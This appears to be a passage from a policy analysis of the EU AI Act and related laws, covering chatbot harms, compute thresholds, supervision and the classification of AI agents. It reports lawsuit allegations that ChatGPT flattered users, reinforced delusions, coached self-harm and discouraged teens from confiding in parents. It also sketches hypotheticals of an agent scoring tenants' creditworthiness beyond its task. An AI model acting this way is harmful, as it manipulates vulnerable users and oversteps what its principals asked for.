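Surveys show that many young people use chatbots for personal matters. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. Among users in that age group, 14% said they confided in it. Their answers show they already knew it was AI, which is another reason to doubt that a notice telling them so would change much.

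In Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*, one of the researchers behind a 2025 British survey says that only 270 of the 1,279 teenagers screened had not used an AI companion. The other 79% is such a high share that the survey probably defined companions broadly. That fits the researcher's argument that general assistants also have flattery and other features that encourage dependence, and that the typical teenager uses AI as a confidant rather than a romantic partner.

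Neither survey measured harm. A child who confides in a chatbot may become isolated, or may get the courage to talk to a parent. Researchers would have to follow users over time or randomly assign them to different chatbots to separate these effects. Similarly, the Rock Health survey of US adults shows that bad answers to health questions could reach many people, but it doesn't show how many answers were bad or how many people acted on them.

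The most serious claims come from lawsuits. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforces their delusions. Florida had already sued in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

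These are allegations, and a complaint includes only the conversations that one side selected. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It told reporters that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. Those figures are relevant to how common the harms are, but they don't rebut the claims, because a low average is compatible with a small group of teenagers talking to ChatGPT for hours.

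OpenAI also stated that it intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over. The French survey covers general-purpose AI as a whole, so it doesn't show how many younger children use ChatGPT, but it suggests that an age limit in a provider's terms doesn't accurately describe who uses such products.

### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Two of the Act's prohibitions apply to chatbots whatever their tier. Article 5(1)(a) bans a system if all of these conditions are met:

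- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion app could meet the first condition if it pleads with users not to leave because its designers found that this sells subscriptions. The assistant that agrees with the manager's plan to stop her medication is a harder case, because nobody may have intended to manipulate her. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that agreeable and empathic behaviour can come from the way developers train language models. The distortion doesn't have to be intentional, since an effect is enough,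 but the word "purposefully" still gives the provider a strong defence.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. The ban again applies only where this materially distorts people's behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Children are clearly covered. The manager might be, if her depression counts as a disability. A recent separation probably isn't the kind of social situation the legislators had in mind, since the Act's recitals give extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples.

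Both bans are also hard to enforce. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* points out that much of the harm from AI companions happens in private conversations, outside the intended use, and affects some users far more than others. It adds that studying these harms in a clinical setting would legally make the chatbot a medical device, which makes evidence harder to collect. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards "feeble". That is fair for dependence, because it usually builds up over months of conversations that each look harmless, and an authority would have to show that a design feature distorted someone's behaviour. But the ban in Article 5(1)(b) is a serious threat to an app that deliberately exploits children.

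### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, may give users of the largest chatbot more protection. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million.

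OpenAI must now assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). These risks include foreseeable negative effects on minors and public health, and serious consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. OpenAI must also pay for a yearly independent audit. It has four months to comply, with a deadline of January 2027 according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

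These duties address the problem much more directly than Article 50 does. They depend on what a service foreseeably does to people, so OpenAI can't avoid them by stating that ChatGPT isn't meant for emotional support. If long conversations late at night predictably leave some users worse off, OpenAI should find that out and respond. The Commission can act if it thinks a company's risk assessment is careless or its countermeasures don't work.

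However, legislators wrote the rules with search results and social media feeds in mind, and it isn't clear what an adequate assessment of millions of private conversations looks like. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect supervision over the coming months to answer many open questions. The threshold is also a poor measure of risk to individuals. A companion app with two million users would escape these duties, although its users may depend on it more than most people depend on ChatGPT.

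### Liability, consumer law and data protection

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence, and injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, so a provider gains less protection from stating a narrow purpose than it does under the AI Act. But the manager would generally have to prove that a defect caused her injury, which is difficult for someone who was already ill. The provider could also argue that bad advice is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product.

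Consumer law bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics. That ban would help if the provider had advertised its assistant as a substitute for a therapist. In November 2026 the Commission proposed to go further with a Digital Fairness Act. The proposal would forbid every trader with an online interface to design or operate it in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would also widen the legal concept of a vulnerable consumer to include people whose judgment is impaired by a grave misfortune or circumstance. That description fits the manager better than anything in Article 5 of the AI Act. It is less clear whether "interface" covers what a chatbot writes as well as its buttons and menus.

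Data protection law gives extra protection to health information, including what the manager writes about her antidepressants. It restricts what the provider may do with her messages but sets no standard for the chatbot's replies.

### The proposed KIDS Act

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions. In September the Commission proposed one for minors. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts unaided on certain social media and video platforms. It would instead require chatbots to be safer by design.

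Roeingh sets out the main duties in Article 14 of the proposal, which would apply to both AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires. Providers would also have to assess risks before release and, unless they are small firms, keep monitoring them afterwards. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

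Article 50 contains none of these duties, which apply because of who can access the product, whatever purpose its provider has given it. But as Roeingh argues, nobody knows exactly where attachment becomes dependence. Comforting a lonely teenager is part of what makes a chatbot useful, and the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old very differently. The rule on memory also has a drawback, because a chatbot that has not retained last night's mention of suicide may miss the meaning of today's message. The exception for safety will help only if the system can identify which memories matter.

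The proposal would not protect the manager, because she is an adult. California's Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026, could protect adults indirectly. It requires chatbot operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors, whether or not adults want them (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

### A light tier or a high-risk entry?

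The case for leaving chatbots in the transparency tier is that most uses are harmless and other laws already deal with much of the rest. Full high-risk duties would require a provider to complete a conformity assessment for a product people mostly use for homework, recipes and emails. Some people would also lose valuable help, such as patient conversation late at night or an explanation of a letter from a landlord's lawyer.

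A related view is that families should decide. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a US technology think tank, favors good parental controls over bans or sweeping age restrictions because children and families differ. This would be more convincing if parents knew more about what their children were doing. In the French survey, parents substantially underestimated how many 11- and 12-year-olds used AI every week, and parents can't set controls on an account they don't know about.

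The case for a stricter tier is that the other laws leave gaps in the manager's protection. She is an adult and isn't being sold anything, and the strictest DSA duties wouldn't apply if she used a smaller company's chatbot. The harm she risks is at least as serious as that of an unfair credit score, and credit scoring is on the high-risk list.

The obvious remedy, adding companion and advice chatbots to Annex III, has two problems. Companionship doesn't fit any of the eight existing areas, so the Commission couldn't add it on its own, and the entry on justice covers tools for judges, not for people seeking legal advice. The larger problem is that a new entry, like the existing ones, would depend on intended purpose. It would cover an app sold as a virtual girlfriend, but the provider of a general assistant could exclude companionship and medical advice on paper while people kept using the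 assistant for both.

The European Policy Centre's alternative avoids some of these problems. The Centre wants the Digital Fairness Act to restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes, and to create a duty of care for AI in emotionally sensitive contexts, with specific obligations about harmful design. Both measures depend more on how people use a product than on how its provider describes it. The duty of care would suit general assistants better than an Annex III entry if it covered adults and specified what providers must test. For example, a provider could simulate conversations lasting several weeks, in which the user gradually becomes more isolated or says she is giving up her medication, and check whether the assistant encourages her. Such a test would cost far less than a full high-risk assessment and would examine the conversations in which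 a notice is least likely to help.

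## How do the rules for models fit with the rules for systems?

The two sets of rules fit together fairly well when one company builds a model and another builds a product on it for a listed use such as hiring. They fit less well for general assistants, whose providers are often subject to both. When a chatbot causes ordinary harm in a use that isn't on any list, it may be that neither set required anyone to test for that harm.

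### From one structure to two

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. It sorted systems by their intended purpose, which suited products such as CV sorters and face recognition software.

The Council tried to fit general-purpose systems into that scheme. It adopted its text in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text applied the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them, to any general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, but it had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion failed if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. This was stricter than the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, under which foreseeable misuse doesn't defeat a consistent exclusion.

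Parliament's text of June 2023 regulated the models instead. Before releasing a foundation model of any size, its provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct in place of binding rules for foundation models. The compromise reached in December 2023 created a separate chapter with documentation duties for nearly all general-purpose models and risk duties only for the most capable ones. The negotiators dropped the Council's special rule, so general-purpose systems went back to the ordinary tiers.

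Gardhouse and colleagues note that general-purpose AI entered the negotiations so late that the rules on it stayed "relatively underspecified". Legislators left much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice.

### What model providers must do

Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define these models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. As a guideline, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ operations, because it can do only one task.

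Under Article 53, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation about the model and its training, and give it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model information about its intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical integration and training data
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The furniture retailer could therefore train a model further on its sofa catalogue without taking on any of these duties.

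Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack and theft. These duties don't depend on an intended purpose, so a provider can't avoid them by stating in the manual that the model is not for hacking.

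### A worked estimate of training compute

A model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

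Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters are counted.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The table compares this model with two invented ones.

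| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Below the guideline figure for general-purpose models |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, with no presumption of systemic risk |
| 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk |

The formula covers the main training run. The legal count is cumulative, so it also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

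A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but the duties apply unless and until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### Is 10²⁵ still the right number?

Training compute is easy to estimate before training and to audit afterwards, but the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, as methods improve, developers need only about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations in mid-2026, like the middle one in the table, would be as capable as one trained with more than 2 × 10²⁶ in mid-2024,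 but the presumption would cover only the older model.

Companies rarely publish their training compute, but Anthropic's chief science officer recently disclosed some information about it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He adds that public estimates have typically been too high.

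This is a serious problem for laws that set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but less so for the EU, whose threshold is ten times lower. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. He expects that figure to bring more Claude models under regulation, which suggests several took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train. So the EU's threshold probably still covers most leading models, but the margin is small. With a sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency, a developer could cut a training run from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ in about fifteen months without losing capability.

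The type of training matters too. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably had the same base model but received extra training in reasoning and more computing time for each answer. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's initial training. The EU's count of training operations includes the extra training but gives every operation the same weight, although the extra training added far more capability per operation.

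Anthropic's data support the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback.

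Some improvements need no extra training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, where the tools and software around the model make it a much better programmer. A small model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, and compute rules typically don't count the compute used to train the larger model.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The Act's definition requires a model to be among the most advanced, and many of these no longer will be. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary. The growing number of models is a reason to raise it, but models also need less compute to reach a given capability, which is a reason to lower it.

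Which reason is stronger depends on whether a model's danger is absolute or relative to other models. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's network doesn't become harmless when a better model comes out, although the hospital's defences may have improved by then. For such dangers, the Act's comparison with the most advanced models seems misguided, and the Commission would do better to rely on tests of what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only to decide which models to examine more closely, and basing safeguards on the results. The Act goes further by imposing all the Article 55 duties as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold. That is defensible as long as the Commission accepts good counterarguments quickly and designates dangerous models below the threshold, since otherwise the duties would depend almost entirely on compute.

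### One model in two products

Suppose the company behind the furniture retailer's assistant trained its model with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. It releases the model only inside the assistant, but the Commission still treats this as placing the model on the market. The company therefore has the duties under Articles 53 and 55 as well as any duties for the assistant. If it sells the assistant "for every task" and excludes no uses, then under the Commission's draft the assistant's duties will include the high-risk duties from December 2027.

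Several duties then come in pairs:

| Subject | Duty for the model | Duty for the high-risk assistant | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Design, training, compute and energy use | Design, purpose, testing and human oversight | Large, because both files describe the model |
| Risk | Large-scale effects across the EU | Harm to people in each listed use, such as unfair rejection of applicants | Small |
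| Incidents | Report to the AI Office | Report to the AI Office | Large if the model caused the incident |
| Security | Protect the model and its infrastructure | Protect the assistant against attacks | Considerable |

This duplication is mostly paperwork, since the same engineers can write both files. The separate risk assessments are worth keeping, because a test of whether the model can help someone build a weapon doesn't measure how it ranks a warehouse worker with a two-year gap in her CV.

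Now suppose a recruitment software company builds a hiring tool on the same model. The AI company keeps its duties for the model, and the recruitment company has the high-risk duties for the tool. These duties overlap little, but the recruitment company has to explain and test a tool whose main component it didn't make. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that model providers are required to disclose enough detail for this, at least for AI agents. The recruitment company has to help users interpret the tool's outputs and notice failures, but the Article 53 documents describe the model in general and need not show how it treats older applicants.

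The written agreement that Article 25 requires between the recruitment company and its supplier should fill this gap. For open-source models, however, the two sets of rules conflict. Article 53 exempts most providers of these models from documenting them for other companies, because anyone can download and inspect them. Article 25(4) has no such exemption for models, so it requires a written agreement between the model's provider and the provider of every high-risk system that uses the model. A developer who publishes a model for free may not know that the recruitment company exists.

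The rules for responding to serious incidents also differ. If the hiring tool causes one, the Act expressly requires the authority to respond, for example by recalling the tool. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that for a model with systemic risk, the Commission can decide whether to respond in a comparable way. They add that it can be hard to establish whether the model, a connected tool or the way someone set up the system caused the harm. The recruitment company might fix its own product while the same fault remains in fifty other products.

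### Harms that neither structure covers

Suppose a start-up offers a chatbot for people in debt. It runs on the middle model in the table, which was trained using 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A user asks which bill to pay first, and the chatbot tells her to pay off her credit card before her rent arrears. She follows the advice and loses her flat.

Debt advice isn't an Annex III use, so the start-up has little more than the transparency duties. The model's provider must write documentation but doesn't have to assess risks, because nothing suggests the model is among the most advanced. Unless the chatbot falls under one of the bans, the Act doesn't require anyone to test whether its advice is sound. The user may have a claim under consumer or contract law, but only after she has lost her home.

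A lower compute threshold would do little to help her, because systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Bad debt advice is not specific to those models, and a weaker model will probably give more of it. Even a provider with Article 55 duties could reasonably conclude that this harm is outside its systemic risk assessment, unless the harm became very widespread.

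Parliament's 2023 text would have partly addressed this, because it required risk reduction for every foundation model. But checks on the model alone might not catch bad debt advice. The Council's text would not have helped, because it also depended on the list of high-risk uses.

The rules leave a related gap when companies add tools to a model. If a small firm lets a model below the threshold use a browser and run its own code, the training compute doesn't change, and neither does the system's tier as long as the advertised use isn't on the list.

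### Who supervises what

The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gave it exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems under Article 75(1), as the text published by Future of Life Institute sets out:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider, or by a company in the same group
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA)

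National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems, as well as some that would otherwise belong to the first group: those related to products in Annex I, those for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the need for coherence and the reach of these systems. It makes sense for one authority to examine both a model and the assistant built around it, because a fault in the assistant's answers may come from the model's training. The AI Office can inspect company premises, order access to a system and make a company's promises binding. If a company doesn't comply, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

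But which authority supervises an AI system depends on whether the same company built the system and its model, rather than on the system's risk. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI builds it on its own models. A national authority supervises Copilot for office workers when Microsoft builds it on OpenAI's models, although both assistants may give a manager the same ranking of the same applicants.

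One hiring decision can involve three or more authorities. If the retailer uses the AI company's own assistant, the AI Office supervises the AI company and a national authority supervises the retailer as deployer. If the retailer uses the recruitment company's tool, the AI Office supervises only the model, and national authorities, possibly in different countries, supervise the recruitment company and the retailer. A national authority that suspects a problem with the AI company's assistant can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

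The wording of Article 75(1) also fits general-purpose systems poorly. If the AI company excluded hiring and the retailer became the provider by using the assistant for it, the obvious supervisor would be a national authority. But supervision under the article depends on who developed the model and the system, and the retailer developed neither. Read literally, the article would put the retailer under the AI Office's supervision. A court would probably avoid that result, because the recitals leave supervision of deployers outside the model provider's group to national authorities.

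The exceptions raise a similar problem. An assistant sold for every task, with no exclusions, is arguably also intended for use by judges and for safety functions in the water supply. National authorities supervise systems for those uses, and the article doesn't specify how to divide responsibility for a single assistant. Dividing it by use is the sensible answer, but the company would then answer to the AI Office about hiring and to a national authority about legal research for judges, even though both uses involve the same assistant.

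ChatGPT is also designated under the DSA, so the Commission starts with the risk assessment and audit that OpenAI produces under that law. Officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies' rights, but it could force the Commission to request the same evidence twice.

### Complementary or incoherent?

The two structures arguably complement each other, because some dangers come from what a model can do, whoever uses it, while others depend on how a company uses it. If the law regulated only uses, each recruitment company would be left to check whether its model could help design a pathogen. Nobody would be responsible for testing a company's hiring tool on real vacancies if the law regulated only models.

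Critics reply that the concepts are too vague to fit together. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about general-purpose models instead of resolving it, using "systemic risk" as a placeholder for what regulators don't know. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on these rules, told the Institute for Law & AI that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Some vagueness is useful, because a precise list of dangerous capabilities from 2023 would have become outdated, while a flexible category lets the Commission act on a model that nobody anticipated. But the need for flexibility doesn't justify the conflict over open-source models or the unclear boundaries in Article 75, which concern who must do what and who checks it. The legislators could fix both without changing the Act's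 design.

The claim that the rules are incoherent is strongest for general assistants, where one company controls the model, the product and the usage policy. The model rules hold the company responsible for large-scale dangers whatever it writes in that policy, but under the system rules it can use a well-drafted exclusion to pass the duties for hiring to the retailer. It is hard to find a principle that explains both results. The two sets of rules don't contradict each other in the case of the debt-advice chatbot. Legislators chose to regulate the most capable models and the listed uses, and left what falls between them largely to other laws.

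## How is an AI agent classified when it chooses its own steps?

An AI agent's tier depends on the purpose its provider gives it before sale, so the steps it later chooses don't by themselves move it into another tier. This works for an agent that a company sells for one use listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants. It works badly when a general agent ends up performing a listed use while pursuing another goal, because it may be unclear whether anyone intended that use.

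### The parts of an agent

Most current agents run in a loop. A language model is given a goal and generates a step, ordinary software carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which generates the next step. The Act mentions few of these parts, so some of the labels below are inferences.

| Part | What it does | Likely legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next step | A general-purpose AI model, often from another company |
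| Instructions | Set the agent's role and limits | Part of the AI system, and evidence of its purpose if the technical documentation includes them |
| Tools | Search the web, send email, fill in forms | Part of the AI system, or another company's product that the system uses |
| Memory | Keeps facts and results for later tasks | Part of the AI system |
| Permissions | Determine, for example, whether the agent may send an email or only draft it | Part of the AI system's design |

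The Act imposes different duties on providers of models and providers of systems. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) treats a component that looks up documents for the model as part of the system, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If the component counted as part of the model, a small firm that connected a model to its own files could easily become a model provider. The same reasoning covers tools and memory, so a start-up that builds an agent on another company's model is normally only a system provider.

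The European Commission applies the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models to agents, so one agent can trigger both sets of rules. The Commission also says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as carrying systemic risk. These features can therefore lead to stricter duties for the company that made the model, even if they don't affect the agent's own tier.

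Hacker and Holweg argue that agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system, even though it refers to outputs such as content and decisions, and agents also act. They say that the list of outputs is not exhaustive, and that an agent's actions follow from text or numbers its model has generated. That seems right, since an agent can't submit a form without first producing the answers. They also classify an agent as a general-purpose AI system if it can serve many purposes, even if its user allows it only a few. This label has little effect on its own, because the risk tiers depend on purpose.

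### "Sort out my flat"

Suppose the furniture retailer hires one of its forty applicants, and she now has to move closer to the warehouse. She tells her personal agent to "sort out my flat". It searches listings, writes to landlords, compares loans for the deposit, fills in a housing benefit form and looks for a mover.

The AI company that sells the agent is its provider at every step. There is no deployer, because the customer's use is personal. The agent's classification depends on the use the company intended, which it had to settle before sale, not on the goal the customer chose or the steps the agent chose. If the company marketed the agent for everything and excluded nothing, the agent would be high-risk under the draft classification guidelines, even for a customer who only wanted recipes. If the company sold it for household tasks, its classification would depend on whether those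 tasks include a use the Act lists as high-risk.

| Step | Her agent | An agent on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flats | Ranks flats: not listed | A property website ranks flats: not listed |
| Contacting landlords | Writes messages: transparency duties at most | A letting company scores her ability to pay: high-risk |
| Borrowing | Compares loans and explains forms: not listed | A lender evaluates her creditworthiness: high-risk |
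| Claiming benefits | Fills in the form: not listed | A housing office checks her eligibility: high-risk |
| Hiring a mover | Ranks self-employed movers: possibly listed | A mover's agent offers a price: not listed |

Her agent mostly stays outside Annex III because it helps an applicant, whereas the relevant entries cover systems that evaluate applicants. The European Commission applies this distinction in several areas of its draft. A tool that adapts a CV to a vacancy is outside the list because the candidate controls it and it plays no part in the employer's selection process. A tool that predicts how an answer on a loan form would affect the chance of approval is also outside the list, if the lender doesn't use it to assess the applicant. The entry on benefits covers only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. Her agent can therefore work out whether she qualifies without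 falling under that entry, but a system that the housing office used for the same task would be high-risk.

The classification depends on whose decision the output supports, even if her agent and the lender's both conclude from her payslips that she can afford €700 a month. The two roles become harder to separate if her agent tells the lender that she is "very likely to repay" and the lender relies on this. Her agent would then be contributing to the lender's assessment, even though its provider may have only wanted to help borrowers.

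The distinction is reasonable because she can ignore her own agent's assessment but not the lender's. Her own agent can still harm her, though. If it overstates her rent on the benefits form, she may have to repay money, and the Act sets no accuracy standard for agents outside the high-risk tier.

Choosing a mover is the hard step to classify. The draft treats a platform's tool for ranking self-employed service providers as high-risk because the ranking affects their access to work. Her agent does something similar if it ranks three movers by reliability. Comparing their quotes is less likely to count as high-risk, because the draft distinguishes evaluating an offer from evaluating the person who makes it. One customer's choice hardly affects a mover's career, but an agent with millions of users could direct as much work as a platform does.

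There is also some disagreement about whether the agent must tell landlords that it is AI. Hacker and Holweg think an agent that sends an email needn't disclose this, because the recipient doesn't interact with the system directly. In its transparency guidelines, the Commission expects disclosure when an agent emails a stranger. The Commission's view is better, at least once the landlord replies and the agent answers, because they are then having a conversation.

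### When nobody chose the listed use

Suppose a letting company tells its agent to "fill the empty flat by the first of the month". The agent decides to ask applicants for payslips and ranks them by how likely they are to pay the rent. Housing counts as an essential private service under the draft, so scoring people's creditworthiness to decide who gets a flat is a use listed in Annex III. Ranking applicants by move-in date would not be, because the annex doesn't cover a private landlord's choice of tenants as such.

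Suppose the agent's provider excluded credit scoring in all its materials. The letting company would become the provider under Article 25(1)(c) if it changed the agent's purpose, but it never asked for a score. CERRE concludes that this provision fits badly when a system's purpose emerges from its behaviour rather than from a deliberate choice about how to use it.

On a strict reading, nobody changed the purpose, so nobody has high-risk duties towards the applicants. That would reward companies for giving agents vague instructions. But it would be too harsh to assume that users intend everything their agents do, because an agent might take a step that no sensible person would connect with the goal.

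A better test would be whether the company's goal made the agent's step likely. Landlords commonly check whether tenants can pay, so a company that tells an agent to choose a tenant should expect it to do the same. If the company had only asked the agent to tidy up a mailing list, it could fairly say that it never intended the agent to score anyone. It could no longer say this once it discovered the scores and kept using them. The Act doesn't contain this test, but the Commission could include it in its planned guidelines on Article 25.

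The bans in Article 5 depend less on the provider's stated purpose. If the letting company's agent searched applicants' social media and rejected one for unrelated behaviour years earlier, this could be social scoring. The Act forbids companies to use systems for social scoring as well as to sell them. Hacker and Holweg rightly conclude that an agent's general purpose is no defence. But they also claim that a provider breaches the bans on social scoring and manipulation if its agent is merely capable of either. That can't be right for manipulation, because almost any advanced chatbot could manipulate someone if a user asked it to, and the ban also requires actual or likely harm.

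### Agents from several companies

The letting company might divide the work among agents from three firms. The first collects documents, the second extracts each applicant's income, and the third recommends a tenant. The first two might look like narrow procedural tools, which could be exempt from the high-risk tier.

Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft would prevent a high-risk system from avoiding that classification by being split into parts. Linked components count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, even if some of them would be exempt separately. The same rule covers agents whose linked actions "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose". Paragraph 76 keeps the exemption for procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to outputs that materially influence the case.

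The letting company's three agents would therefore probably form one high-risk system, even though they come from different firms. A separate agent that only books viewings would not be part of that system. The rule makes sense, because an applicant suffers the same harm from a bad score whether one program or three produced it.

However, the rule covers only classification, and the draft doesn't identify the provider of the combined system. The letting company is the most natural candidate, because it joined the agents and put the result into service under its own name. The other firms would then be suppliers that have to give it information. A small letting company may not realise that connecting three subscriptions has made it responsible for a conformity assessment.

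The tenant's own agent should not become part of this system just because it sends her payslips to the letting company's agent. On a very literal reading it might, since the outputs of both agents jointly influence the decision. But the agents don't share a high-risk purpose, because hers is used to get her a flat and the company's is used to choose between applicants. Including her agent would also treat helping an applicant as the same thing as evaluating one.

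Temporary combinations are harder to classify. The letting company's agent may find another company's credit-checking agent online and use it only once. The draft refers to components "configured as intended to be used" for a listed purpose, which suggests that someone designed the combination beforehand. There may be no such person if the agent finds the credit checker by itself.

### When a changed agent needs a new assessment

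Under Article 3(23), a *substantial modification* is a change to a system already on the market that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose the provider assessed. The system then needs a new assessment, and a customer who made the change becomes its provider.

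This matters mainly for agents that are already high-risk. If the tenant's personal agent isn't high-risk, its provider can add any number of tools without a new assessment, as long as the agent's purpose doesn't come to include a listed use. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment to compare a change against.

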